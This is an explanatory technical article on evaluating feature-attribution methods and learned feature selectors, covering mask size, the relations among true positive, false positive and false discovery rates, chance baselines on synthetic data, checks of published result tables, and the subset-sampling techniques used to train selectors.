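# Comparing feature-attribution methods with learned selectors at equal selection rates: mask size and the true positive, false positive and false discovery rates

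## Scores, selectors and masks

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it mattered. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a patient's record. LIME and SHAP are widely used attribution methods. A newer family of methods, which includes L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and LEX, trains a neural network called a selector to choose which features to keep for each input. Researchers test both families on data for which they know which features matter, and count how many relevant and irrelevant features each method selects. Both counts depend on the total number of features selected, so a fair comparison requires both families to select the same number.

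### LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to a complicated one near a single input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) first represent the input as a row of ones, one for each component that a person could recognise, which is a word in text or a patch of similar neighbouring pixels (a "super-pixel") in an image. They then set random groups of these ones to zero, which removes the words or turns the patches grey, and record the model's output on each altered input. Finally, they fit a linear regression of the outputs on the zeros and ones, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original and limiting how many components the regression may use. This yields one coefficient per component, whose sign shows whether the component counts towards the prediction or against it. In the paper's example, a model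 predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME uses only the model's outputs, but it requires many of them, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes in the paper's experiments.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. When no feature is known, the expected output is the average prediction. As the features are revealed one at a time, the expected output moves to the actual prediction, and each feature gets credit for the change when it is revealed. This credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over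 all possible orders. For example, suppose a model outputs the product of two independent features, x1 and x2, each with mean zero, and the input has x1 = 1 and x2 = −2. The expected output is 0 when at most one feature is known and −2 when both are. Whichever feature is revealed second gets the whole −2, so each receives −1 on average. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

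An exact calculation needs the expected output for every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice SHAP is an approximation. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values. The treatment of the features not yet known adds a further approximation. Ideally, one averages over the values they are likely to take given the known features, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this distribution is typically unknown. The common shortcut draws the values as if they were independent of the known features. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, says this shortcut can mislead when features depend strongly on one another, partly because it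 runs the model on implausible combinations that never occurred in training.

### Selectors and predictors

A selector takes in the whole input and outputs, in one pass, which features to keep. A second network, the predictor, receives only those features and outputs a label, and the quality of its predictions is the test of the selection. Training rewards good predictions and either penalises or caps the number of features kept, which pushes the selector towards small subsets that still suffice for good predictions. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) calls such methods amortised, because most of the computing happens once, during training, and each later explanation takes little computing.

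Methods in this family differ in how they control subset size and train the predictor. In L2X, introduced in *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song et al., 2018), the user fixes the number of features in advance. *INVASE* (Yoon et al., 2019) lets the number vary from one input to the next. REAL-X (Jethani et al.) trains the predictor on randomly chosen subsets, so that the predictor does not adapt to the selector. LEX (Latent Variable as Explanation) is a general statistical model with interchangeable parts. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau et al., 2023) proposes LEX and shows that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are special cases of it, apart from differences in how they are optimised.

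### From scores to masks

These outputs cannot be compared directly. Suppose an attribution method gives four features the scores 0.6, −0.3, 0.05 and 0, and a selector keeps the first two. Whether the methods agree depends on whether 0.05 is large enough to count, which the scores alone do not determine. Using one threshold for all attribution methods would not solve the problem. A LIME score is a coefficient in a local regression, while a SHAP score is a share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so a threshold that suits one has no particular meaning for the other.

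*Towards Rigorous Interpretations* (Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue, 2021) splits attribution into two tasks: scoring features, or groups of features, by their responsibility for the outcome, and using those scores to return a small subset as the rationale. SHAP scores features and leaves the user to choose the subset. LIME goes a little further by capping how many components get a weight. A selector returns the subset, but it can also compute scores. The L2X network computes a weight for every feature and keeps the features with the largest weights, and a LEX selector can output the probability of selecting each feature. But training shapes these numbers only through the subsets they produce, and a selection probability of 0.9 does not measure how much the feature influences the prediction.

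The survey *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reaches much the same division by classifying 26 explanation methods according to how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the result. SHAP summarises it with Shapley values and LIME with an additive model, while L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all select a high-value subset of features.

The rule for turning scores into a subset can decide a comparison that appears to be about the scores, as an experiment by Afchar and colleagues shows. They generated 1,000 artificial classification tasks, with 2 to 11 features, in which exactly one feature was the right answer at each point they tested. When they turned scores into subsets with a tuned cut-off, LIME (in its version for categorical data) found the right subset 32.4% of the time and L2X 51.8%. When they instead used the knowledge that only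 one feature was right and took the top-scoring one, LIME rose to 61.9% and L2X to 52.5%. The order of the two methods reversed although LIME's feature scores were the same in both rounds. The results are weak evidence about which method is better in general, because L2X had to learn from samples while LIME could use the exact probabilities.

Both kinds of output can be expressed as a mask, a vector with one entry per feature, where one means "selected" and zero means "not selected". The number of ones is the mask size, k, and the selection rate is r = k/D, where D is the number of features. A selector's subset is already a mask. The evaluator converts a list of scores into one by selecting the k features with the highest scores.

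To judge a mask, an evaluator also needs a relevant set of size s, which contains the features that the benchmark counts as correct to select for a given input. Jethani and colleagues formalize the underlying goal as finding the smallest subset of features whose values give each possible label the same probability as the full input does. On artificial data, the evaluator can read this subset off the formula that generated the labels. Photographs and medical records usually have no such formula, so someone has to judge which parts of the input ought to matter.

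Most networks take a fixed number of inputs, so an unselected feature has to be replaced with something before the input goes to the predictor. This replacement is called imputation. The simplest option is a constant, and L2X uses zero. The alternative is to sample values from a distribution, ideally that of the missing features given the kept ones, and average the predictor's outputs over the samples. Senetaire and colleagues call these options single and multiple imputation, terms they borrow from the statistics of missing data. LIME and SHAP also have to replace the features they hide, and LIME's grey patches are a constant filler. No filler is entirely neutral. For example, in an image of a white digit on a black background, the background value is zero, so a predictor that receives a zero cannot tell a hidden pixel from a black one.

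### Explaining a model and explaining the data

LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, which explain an already trained model. They try to identify the features that model uses, whether or not those are the right ones. Selectors can also work post hoc if their training target is the output of an existing model. They can instead train on the true labels, which Senetaire and colleagues call the in-situ regime. The model being explained is then the selector and predictor together, and the selector learns which features are needed to predict the labels.

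The difference can change which explanation counts as correct. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on American health-survey data to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. They then computed Shapley values in two ways. Treating hidden features as independent of the known ones gave body mass index a score of exactly zero, which is correct for the model. Accounting for the correlations in the data gave it some importance, because body mass index carries information about the features the model does use. A reader who wants to know how the model works would call the second score a mistake, but an epidemiologist might find it more useful.

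Two further tests in the same paper favored different scores. For loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default, resetting the highest-ranked features to their average values reduced the predicted risk much further when the ranking came from the scores that ignore correlations. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the scores that respect correlations recovered more of the 40. These results support the conclusion of Chen, Janizek and colleagues that the choice depends on the application.

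Benchmarks with a known set of relevant features usually take that set from the data, not from the model being explained. A post-hoc method may therefore score worse for correctly reporting that the model relies on a correlated substitute for a relevant feature. This risk is smaller, but still present, when the features are independent and the model has learned the labels well. A gap between LIME and a selector trained in situ may also arise partly because the two explain different models.

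### The data set S1

Senetaire and colleagues test LEX on three artificial data sets. The first, S1, is small enough to work through by hand. Each input has 11 features, x1 to x11, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The label y is 0 or 1, and the sign of x11 determines which of the other features set the probability that y is 1.

| Case | Probability that y = 1 | Relevant set | Size s |
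|---|---|---|---|
| x11 negative | 1 / (1 + exp(x1·x2)) | x1, x2, x11 | 3 |
| x11 zero or positive | 1 / (1 + exp(x3² + x4² + x5² + x6² − 4)) | x3, x4, x5, x6, x11 | 5 |

Since x11 is symmetric around zero, each case occurs half the time. In the first case, the label tends to be 1 when x1 and x2 have opposite signs. The probability is about 0.88 when x1 = 1 and x2 = −2, for example. Neither feature is informative without the other, because the sign of their product can't be predicted from either one alone. In the second case, the label tends to be 1 when x3 to x6 are all fairly close to zero. The probability is about 0.95 when each of them is 0.5. The features x7 to x10 never affect the label.

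The feature x11 appears in neither formula, but it belongs to the relevant set in both cases. Someone who knew x1 and x2 but not x11 could not tell whether the first formula applied, and would have to average over the two cases. Jethani and colleagues use the term control-flow feature for a feature like this, which decides which other features determine the label. Senetaire and colleagues credit their artificial data to the L2X paper, although the four datasets there have ten features each, and in the one with a switch, the switching feature comes from two Gaussians centred at 3 and −3.

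S1 illustrates why unequal mask sizes mislead. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the relevant set that the mask selects. When x11 is positive, the relevant set has five members. A method that selects x3, x4, x5 and x11 makes no wrong selections but misses one relevant feature, so its TPR is 4/5. A second method that selects all 11 features has a TPR of 1 on every input, but here six of its selections are wrong. By TPR alone, the second method ranks higher, although it doesn't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones.

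A comparison that counts only wrong selections doesn't penalize a method for missing relevant features. A method that always selects only x11 never makes a wrong selection on S1, but it finds just a third of the relevant set in one case and a fifth in the other.

Senetaire and colleagues point out that, without some constraint on the number of features, LEX can learn a selector that keeps every feature for every input. In their main experiments they fix the selection rate, and on S1 they repeat the test at every mask size from 2 to 9. At a fixed size, a method can raise its TPR only by replacing an irrelevant feature with a relevant one.

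## What the three error rates measure when the mask size is fixed

At a fixed mask size, any swap of features that raises the TPR also lowers the false positive rate (FPR) and the false discovery rate (FDR), by amounts determined by the mask size, the size of the relevant set and the number of features. Papers that compare explanation methods often report two or three of these rates, but if all masks have the same size, the extra rates usually add no evidence. The exceptions are data sets such as S1, where some inputs have more relevant features than others.

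### Four counts and three rates

One input has D features, s of them relevant, and a mask selects k features. If t of the selected features are relevant, the other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | t | k − t | k |
| Not selected | s − t | D − s − k + t | D − k |
| Total | s | D − s | D |

The three rates are ratios of these counts:

- TPR = t / s
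- FPR = (k − t) / (D − s)
- FDR = (k − t) / k

FPR and FDR have the same numerator, the number of irrelevant features selected. FPR divides it by the number of irrelevant features in the input, and FDR by the number of features in the mask. In statistics, FDR usually means an expected proportion, which some procedures keep below a chosen limit by adjusting how many features they select. In these benchmarks it is the average proportion observed.

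For example, when x11 is positive in an S1 input, the relevant features are x3 to x6 and x11. A mask that selects x3, x4, x5, x8 and x11 has four correct selections and one wrong one. Its TPR is 4/5 = 0.80, its FDR is 1/5 = 0.20 and its FPR is 1/6 ≈ 0.17. Replacing x8 with x6 raises the TPR to 1 and lowers the other two rates to 0.

The general relation takes two lines of algebra. Since t = s·TPR, the definition of FDR becomes

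FDR = 1 − t/k = 1 − (s/k)·TPR.

And since the number of wrong selections is k·FDR,

FPR = k·FDR / (D − s).

Once k, s and D are fixed, each rate determines the other two. A method with a higher TPR must have a lower FDR and a lower FPR, so the three rates rank methods identically. A paper that reports that its method wins on all three has therefore reported only one finding. When k = s, TPR + FDR = 1.

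Both relations are linear, so they also hold for averages over many inputs, provided that k and s are the same for every input. They hold for averages over many masks of one input too, which matters because some selectors choose at random. Senetaire and colleagues, for example, sample 100 masks from the selector, compute the three rates for each and average them. A t-test comparing two methods has the same p-value whichever rate it uses, so testing more than one rate gives no independent confirmation. The F1 score, a common summary of correct and wrong selections, equals 2t/(k + s) and so gives the same ranking.

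The data set S3, used by Senetaire and colleagues, meets these conditions. Its relevant features are x11 and either x3 to x6 (when x11 is negative) or x7 to x10 (otherwise), so s is 5 for every input. The paper plots both TPR and FDR against the selection rate. At any given rate on S3, the two plots show the same result on different scales. On S1 and S2, where s is either 3 or 5, the two results can differ.

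### Best possible and random masks

A mask cannot contain more relevant features than it has places, or more than exist. The number of correct selections t is therefore at most the smaller of k and s, which limits all three rates:

- TPR is at most min(1, k/s).
- FDR is at least max(0, 1 − s/k).
- FPR is at least max(0, (k − s)/(D − s)).

Even a perfect method will miss relevant features if the mask is too small and include irrelevant ones if it is too large. For example, *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) set k = 1 for L2X on the Syn1 data set, in which the label depends on the product of two features. L2X's TPR therefore could not exceed 0.5, although its FDR could still have been zero.

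The other reference point is a mask that selects k of the D features at random. Each feature, relevant or not, has a probability k/D of being selected, so TPR and FPR both average k/D, the selection rate r. On average, the selected features contain the same proportion of irrelevant ones as the whole input, so FDR averages 1 − s/D whatever the mask size.

For S1, the following values average over the two equally likely cases, s = 3 and s = 5.

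| Mask size k | Highest possible TPR | Lowest possible FDR | Lowest possible FPR | TPR and FPR of random masks | FDR of random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

No mask size allows a perfect score on all three rates for S1. The table also shows that large masks make it harder to tell good methods from useless ones. With nine of 11 features selected, a perfect ranking has an FDR of 0.56 and random selection has an FDR of 0.64, a difference of only eight percentage points. With five features selected, the difference is 44 points.

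These reference values help interpret the results in *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), which introduces a selector of that name and compares it with seven other methods on six artificial data sets, Syn1 to Syn6. Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 are the same as S1, S2 and S3. SHAP, LIME and L2X need a mask size from the user, and the paper used k = 5 on Syn4. SHAP had a TPR of 72% and an FDR of 38%, LIME 54% and 51%, and L2X 44% and 65%. Random masks would average 45% and 64%, so L2X did no better than chance in this experiment.

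Ellinson and colleagues point out that k = 5 can overestimate FDR on Syn4 and Syn5, because half of the inputs have only three relevant features. Even a perfect ranking would have an FDR of 20%, which is the lower limit. REAL-X, which chooses its own mask size, had an FDR of 15% on Syn4, so a perfect attribution method that must select five features would rank below it by FDR alone.

The chance level also depends on whether results are summarised by the mean or the median. Ellinson and colleagues report medians over 20 runs. On Syn1, where two of the 11 features matter, they give a TPR of 0% for LASSO, a linear regression that pushes most of its coefficients to zero and selects the same features for every input. A method that picks two features at random in each run has a mean TPR of 18%, but it misses both relevant features about 65% of the time, so its median TPR is most likely to be 0%,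 the same as LASSO's.

A method can score near the chance level without selecting at random. On Syn6, a mask that always contained x3 to x7 would get four of five features right in one case and one of five in the other. Its average TPR would be 50%, close to the 45% of random masks and to LIME's reported 51%. Such a method would have found most of the relevant features for one case and applied the same mask to both, but the average TPR can't distinguish it from a method that has found little about either case.

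### Why the false positive rate looks small on large inputs

FPR is the number of wrong selections divided by the number of irrelevant features, which can be very large. Suppose a mask selects five features, all of them wrong, on an input with five relevant features. If the input has 11 features, FPR is 5/6, or 83%. If it has 100 features, FPR is 5/95, or about 5%. In both cases FDR is 100%.

Published results show FDR rising while FPR falls. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (Peng, Fang and Li, 2023) reprints results from the INVASE paper for the data sets Syn1 to Syn6, first with 11 features and then with 89 irrelevant features added. On Syn3, which has four relevant features, the additional features lowered L2X's TPR from 69.4% to 57.7% and raised its FDR from 30.6% to 42.3%. These figures imply masks of four features in both versions. The corresponding FPR, which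 the tables do not include, fell from 17.5% (4 × 0.306 / 7) to 1.8% (4 × 0.423 / 96). Judged by FPR, L2X improved tenfold, although it selected more irrelevant features.

FDR also depends on input size, because adding irrelevant features makes the task harder. A random mask of four features has an expected FDR of 64% with 11 features and 96% with 100. So although L2X made more mistakes on the larger input, it was further from chance. Neither rate can be compared across inputs of different sizes without its reference value.

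Fixing the selection rate instead of the mask size limits FPR differently. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so a mask with a selection rate of 10% contains 78 of them. If 78 pixels are relevant and the mask misses them all, FPR is 78/706, or 11%. This is the worst possible result, though it may look respectable on a scale from 0 to 100%. Evaluators can avoid this misreading by comparing FPR with the selection rate, which is the expected FPR of a random mask.

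### When the relevant set changes size

The three rates can rank methods differently when s varies between inputs, even if k is fixed. Suppose two selectors each select five features on every S1 input. Selector A finds all three relevant features when x11 is negative and three of the five when it is positive. Selector B finds two of the three when x11 is negative and four of the five when it is positive. Over one input of each kind, each selector makes six correct selections and four wrong ones.

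| Selector | Correct, x11 negative (s = 3) | Correct, x11 positive (s = 5) | TPR | FDR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

A has the better TPR, B has the better FPR, and they tie on FDR, because the rates give different weights to a correct selection. One more correct selection adds 1/3 to an input's TPR when s is 3 but only 1/5 when s is 5. This favours A, which does better on the inputs with few relevant features. One fewer wrong selection lowers an input's FPR by 1/8 when there are eight irrelevant features and by 1/6 when there are six, which favours B. FDR always divides by five, so it gives every selection the same weight.

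The rates disagree because they are averaged input by input. If an evaluator adds up the counts over one input of each kind before computing the rates, both selectors find six of eight relevant features and select four of 14 irrelevant ones, so they tie on all three rates. Reporting the two cases separately also removes the disagreement, since s is constant within each case. It also shows that A is better in one case and B in the other, which can't be seen from any average over both cases.

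Neither selector needs to respond to the input. A could always select x1, x2, x3, x4 and x11, and B could always select x1, x3, x4, x5 and x11. The results of Ellinson and colleagues include a real example, a random forest, which averages many decision trees and yields one importance ranking for the whole data set. On Syn4, it had a TPR of 67% and an FDR of 40%. The only fixed mask of five features that produces these figures is x3, x4, x5, x6 and x11. It finds one of three relevant features in the first case and all five in the second. Its FPR is 25%, lower than that of A or B, so the random forest would have both the lowest TPR and the lowest FPR of the three.

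At k = 5 on S1, two methods with the same total number of correct selections can differ in TPR by at most 20 points. Weighting alone therefore cannot explain the 28-point gap between SHAP and L2X on Syn4. It could explain the 10-point gap between LIME and L2X, but LIME also made more correct selections, since its FDR was 51% and L2X's was 65%.

### Checking published tables

The first relation can also be solved for the mask size:

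k = s·TPR / (1 − FDR).

A reader can often work out how many features each method selected from the TPR, the FDR and the size of the relevant set, even when the paper doesn't report it. The *Hide&Seek* results are a good test because Ellinson and colleagues state their mask sizes. Five of their eight methods use a preset size, and on four of the six data sets this size equals the number of relevant features for every input. In all 20 of these results, TPR and FDR add up to 100%. On Syn4 and Syn5, where k is sometimes larger than s, every total is above 100%.

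A medical-informatics paper provides an example of what the check can uncover. In *Interpretable instance disease prediction based on causal feature selection and effect analysis*, Chen, Zhang and Qin (2022) test their own selector against LIME and Shapley values on three artificial data sets. Each data set has 11 features, of which two are relevant in the first set and four in each of the others. The table below gives each result as TPR + FDR, in percent, with the sum.

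| Data set | LIME | Shapley | Their selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset1 | 13.8 + 86.2 = 100 | 60.4 + 39.6 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Dataset2 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 93.3 + 6.7 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Dataset3 | 98.1 + 1.9 = 100 | 65.2 + 9.1 = 74.3 | 92 + 0 = 92 |

The article's main text does not give the number of features that LIME or Shapley selected, and the definitions of TPR and FDR are in an additional file. But TPR and FDR add up to 100% in all three LIME results and the first two Shapley results, as they do when the mask is the same size as the relevant set. So both methods apparently selected two features on Dataset1. If so, LIME's TPR of 13.8% is slightly below the 18% for random masks, while Shapley's 60.4% is well above it. The label in Dataset1 depends on the product of two features, as in the first case of S1, and a linear fit such as LIME's can easily miss this.

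Shapley's result on Dataset3 doesn't fit a fixed mask size. Its TPR of 65.2% and FDR of 9.1% add up to 74.3%, and the formula gives a mask size of 2.87, which is not a whole number. With three features selected, the same TPR would imply an FDR of 13.1%. The mask size could have varied between inputs, but nothing in the other five results for LIME and Shapley suggests that it did.

A copying error is more likely. In the INVASE results that Peng and colleagues reprint, Shapley has a TPR of 90.9% and an FDR of 9.1% on the same task, which add up to 100%. The figure 65.2 appears there as Shapley's TPR on the next data set, Syn4. Every other LIME and Shapley figure in the article by Chen, Zhang and Qin matches the reprinted ones exactly. Independent experiments are unlikely to agree so closely, so the LIME and Shapley figures probably come from the INVASE paper. The figures for the article's own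 selector also match those for INVASE, but this is weaker evidence because two of the three results are perfect scores.

Chen, Zhang and Qin describe their selector as substantially better than LIME and Shapley on both rates. With the correction, its lead over Shapley in TPR on Dataset3 would shrink from 27 points to one. LIME already has a higher TPR on that dataset than the selector, 98.1% against 92%. The selector's FDR is zero, so it never chose a wrong feature, and its TPR then implies an average mask of 3.7 features. With masks of four features, LIME missed fewer relevant features but made a few wrong selections. Which of the two did better depends on how serious each kind of error is. That question doesn't arise between LIME and Shapley when their masks are the same size.

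The same check finds another suspect figure in the tables of Peng and colleagues. For Syn1 with 100 features, they list Shapley with a TPR of 4.4% and an FDR of 85.6%, which add up to 90%. The two rates add up to 100% for all the other methods with a preset mask size on that data set, so the FDR may be a misprint for 95.6%.

Where s varies, the arithmetic gives a range for the mask size instead of a single value, but the range can still explain differences between papers. In the reprinted INVASE results, LIME has a TPR of 40.7% and an FDR of 49.4% on Syn4. If the masks had five features, this FDR would mean an average of 2.5 correct selections per input, and TPR would be at least 50.6% because no input has more than five relevant features. The masks must therefore have had fewer than the five features that Ellinson and colleagues used. Four is the likely size, because it is the average of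 three and five and fits another row of the table almost exactly. On Syn5, a tree-based method has a TPR of 56.8% and an FDR of 37.5%, and a four-feature mask that always contains x11 and three of the features x7 to x10 would have 56.7% and 37.5%.

In the *Hide&Seek* experiments, the random forest had a TPR of 67% and an FDR of 40% on Syn5, which is what a fixed mask with x11 and all four of those features produces. This TPR is ten points higher than the one in the other paper, probably because the two methods found much the same features and the random forest was allowed to select one more, not because it is better at finding relevant features.

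Mask size does not explain some differences between papers. On Syn1, L2X has a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 0% in the INVASE results, but a TPR of 30% and an FDR of 70% in those of Ellinson and colleagues. The TPR and FDR add up to 100% in both papers, so L2X selected two features in each. The difference may come from the training or the settings, but the rates are not enough to determine the cause.

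FDR adds information to TPR when a method sets its own mask size. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) compares methods on a regression task in which only a few of many features matter. SHAP and LIME were given the number of features to select and had TPRs of 73% and 50%, with FDRs of 27% and 49%. INVASE, which set the number itself, had a TPR of 99% and an FDR of 87%. Together, these two rates imply that INVASE selected seven or eight features for every relevant one, which its TPR alone would not show.

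### Precision, recall and ROC curves

TPR is also called recall or sensitivity. Precision is the share of selected features that are relevant, so it equals 1 − FDR. Specificity is the share of irrelevant features that the mask leaves out, so it equals 1 − FPR.

Two common plots show how these quantities change as the mask grows. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. For an attribution method, each mask size from 1 to D gives one point on each curve. A comparison at a single mask size uses one point per method.

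In the ROC plot, all masks of size k for a given s lie on a straight line:

s·TPR + (D − s)·FPR = k.

The line slopes downwards, so a mask with a higher TPR always has a lower FPR. This shows geometrically that the three rates rank masks of the same size in the same order. If the masks have different sizes, their points lie on different lines, and one method can have both a higher TPR and a higher FPR than another. In the precision-recall plot, masks of size k lie on a line through the origin, because precision equals (s/k) times recall. A better mask therefore has both higher precision and higher recall.

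The best method at one mask size may not be the best at another, since the curves can cross. On S1, Senetaire and colleagues found that filling in the unselected features with samples from a Gaussian distribution gave better selections than using a constant, but only once the mask size approached five. They trained a separate model for each selection rate, so a feature selected at k = 3 may be missing at k = 4. This cannot happen when an evaluator takes the k highest-scoring features from a fixed ranking.

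The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises a whole ranking of features. It is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. But in papers on selectors, the AUROC columns usually measure how well a model predicts the labels, as they do in the papers by Jethani and colleagues and by Chen, Zhang and Qin. A selector can have a high AUROC in this sense and still select the wrong features.

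## How learned selectors are held to a selection rate

After computing LIME or SHAP scores, an evaluator can produce a mask of any size by keeping the highest-scoring features. A selector learns which features to keep during training, so training must also account for the mask size. L2X and the main LEX experiments use a sampler that produces masks of a chosen size. INVASE and REAL-X penalize each selected feature during training, so their selection rate results from training and isn't set in advance.

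### Training through a discrete mask

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the predictions. A selector that outputs a mask of zeros and ones can't be trained this way directly, because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the mask unchanged and occasionally flips a whole feature, which gives no useful gradient. Trying every mask is also impractical. An input with 11 features has 462 possible masks of size five, and an image has far more.

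The usual solution is to have the selector output probabilities and to sample masks from them during training. The expected prediction quality then changes smoothly with the probabilities, and the remaining problem is to estimate its gradient from a few sampled masks.

INVASE uses a gradient estimator called REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each sampled mask according to how well the predictor did with it. Suppose a single feature has a selection probability of 0.5, and the predictor gives the true label a log-probability of −0.2 with the feature and −0.7 without it. The true gradient with respect to the selection probability is the difference, 0.5. REINFORCE uses one sampled mask at a time, so its estimate is −0.4 if the mask includes the feature and 1.4 if it doesn't. These estimates average to 0.5, but the first has the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of −0.45 from both log-probabilities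 would make both estimates exactly 0.5. INVASE trains a third network, which takes all the features as input, to supply such a baseline. According to Senetaire and colleagues, INVASE's developers conceded during peer review that this did not improve the results.

L2X avoids REINFORCE by relaxing the mask, replacing its zeros and ones with numbers in between so that the predictor's output has an ordinary gradient with respect to the mask. The resulting gradient estimates vary less from sample to sample than REINFORCE's, but they are biased because the final explanation cannot contain a half-selected feature. REAL-X uses REBAR, which combines the two approaches by taking the prediction from a relaxed mask as the baseline for REINFORCE and adding a correction that removes the bias.

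### L2X and repeated draws

In the L2X paper, Chen and colleagues start from a method for drawing one feature. The selector gives each feature i a probability p_i. Adding random noise G_i from a Gumbel distribution to log p_i, and taking the feature with the highest total, is the same as drawing a feature with these probabilities. To get a gradient, they replace "take the highest" with a softmax:

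C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ)

The result is a Concrete vector, also known as a Gumbel-softmax vector, whose entries add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how close the vector is to a choice of a single feature, with one entry at 1 and the rest at 0. If two features have noisy totals of 1.0 and 0.8, their entries are 0.55 and 0.45 at τ = 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 0.1, the setting in the L2X experiments.

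To select k features, L2X draws k independent Concrete vectors and takes the largest value in each position. Several draws can land on the same feature, so a training mask contains at most k features and often fewer. At low temperature, the average number of distinct features is

Σ_i (1 − (1 − p_i)^k).

Four draws with replacement from ten equally likely features select an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9⁴) = 3.44 distinct features. All four draws differ only about half the time.

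The shortfall gets worse as the selector improves. A selector that assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four relevant features produces masks with an average of only 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) = 2.73 distinct features, and 9% of its masks contain all four. The predictor therefore trains mostly on two or three features at a time, even though k is 4.

When L2X explains an input after training, it drops the noise and keeps the k features with the largest weights, so the mask has exactly k features. Jethani and colleagues ran L2X with k = 5 on S3, where every input has five relevant features, and report a TPR of 81.0% and an FDR of 19.0%. These add up to 100%, as they must when the mask also has five features. Masks with repeated draws would have given a lower total. Repeated draws therefore affect what L2X learns but not the size of the masks being compared.

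*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) gives the example of a six-word film review. L2X may select up to ten words, enough for the whole review, but its draws missed some of them, and the confidence of the model that judges the review fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Even if all six words were equally likely, ten independent draws would miss about one of them on average.

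### Samplers that select exactly k

Xie and Ermon avoid repeats by adding Gumbel noise to each feature's log-weight only once and selecting the k features with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing features one at a time without replacement, where each remaining feature's probability is proportional to its weight. For example, suppose four features have weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and k = 2. The last two features can be drawn in either order, so the probability of selecting both is 0.3 × 0.4/0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3/0.6 ≈ 0.37.

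Taking the k highest totals has no useful gradient, so relaxed subset sampling replaces it with k softmaxes in sequence. Each softmax gives every feature a share, and the shares add up to 1. The procedure then lowers each feature's total according to the share it just received, so that other features can get larger shares in the next round. After k rounds, it adds up each feature's shares. These sums add up to exactly k at any temperature, and they approach the zeros and ones of a true mask as the temperature approaches zero.

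Xie and Ermon prove that at temperatures of 1 or more, the relaxed values rank the features in the same order as their noisy totals. At temperatures between 0 and 1, the order can change. In their example with two features, k = 2 and a temperature of 0.4, the relaxed values are 1.05 and 0.95, and the feature with the lower total gets the larger value. For the four weights above, the frequencies of the possible masks stayed within 0.016 of the true distribution (in total variation distance) in 10,000 samples at each of three temperatures from 0.1 to 10.

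The sampler can represent only some distributions over masks. For masks of five features out of 11, a general distribution has 461 free parameters, while the sampler's has 10. For instance, it cannot select x1 and x2 together half the time and x3 and x4 together the other half without also selecting mixed pairs such as x1 and x3. A selector can partly avoid this restriction because it sees the input and can give different weights to different cases.

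Replacing L2X's sampler with this one made little difference in tests on film reviews. The original model made the same prediction from ten selected words as from the full review in 91.7% of cases, compared with 90.7% for L2X. When the features were sentences instead of words, the figures were 83.2% and 82.9%.

When LEX fixes the selection rate, it uses relaxed subset sampling, which can leave a feature partly selected. However, the imputation model that samples values for unselected features requires each feature to be either selected or missing, so it cannot handle a pixel that is 70% selected. Senetaire and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator. In the forward pass, LEX keeps the k features with the largest relaxed values and discards the rest, so the predictor always receives a binary mask of size k. In the backward pass, LEX computes the gradient as if it had used the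 relaxed values. This introduces some bias but keeps the mask size exact in training and testing.

Running k softmaxes one after another is slow for large masks. A 10% mask of a 1,568-pixel image requires 157 of them. *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* (2024) cites this slowness, along with the biased gradients, as a limitation of relaxed subset sampling. *SIMPLE* (2022) instead draws exact masks of size k and computes the gradient from each feature's exact probability of being in such a mask. In its experiments, this gradient estimate had lower bias and variance than those of relaxed subset sampling and REINFORCE. Neural Conditional Poisson Subset Sampling, also covered in the 2024 paper, scales better but allows masks slightly smaller or larger than k, so an evaluator would still have to trim or extend them.

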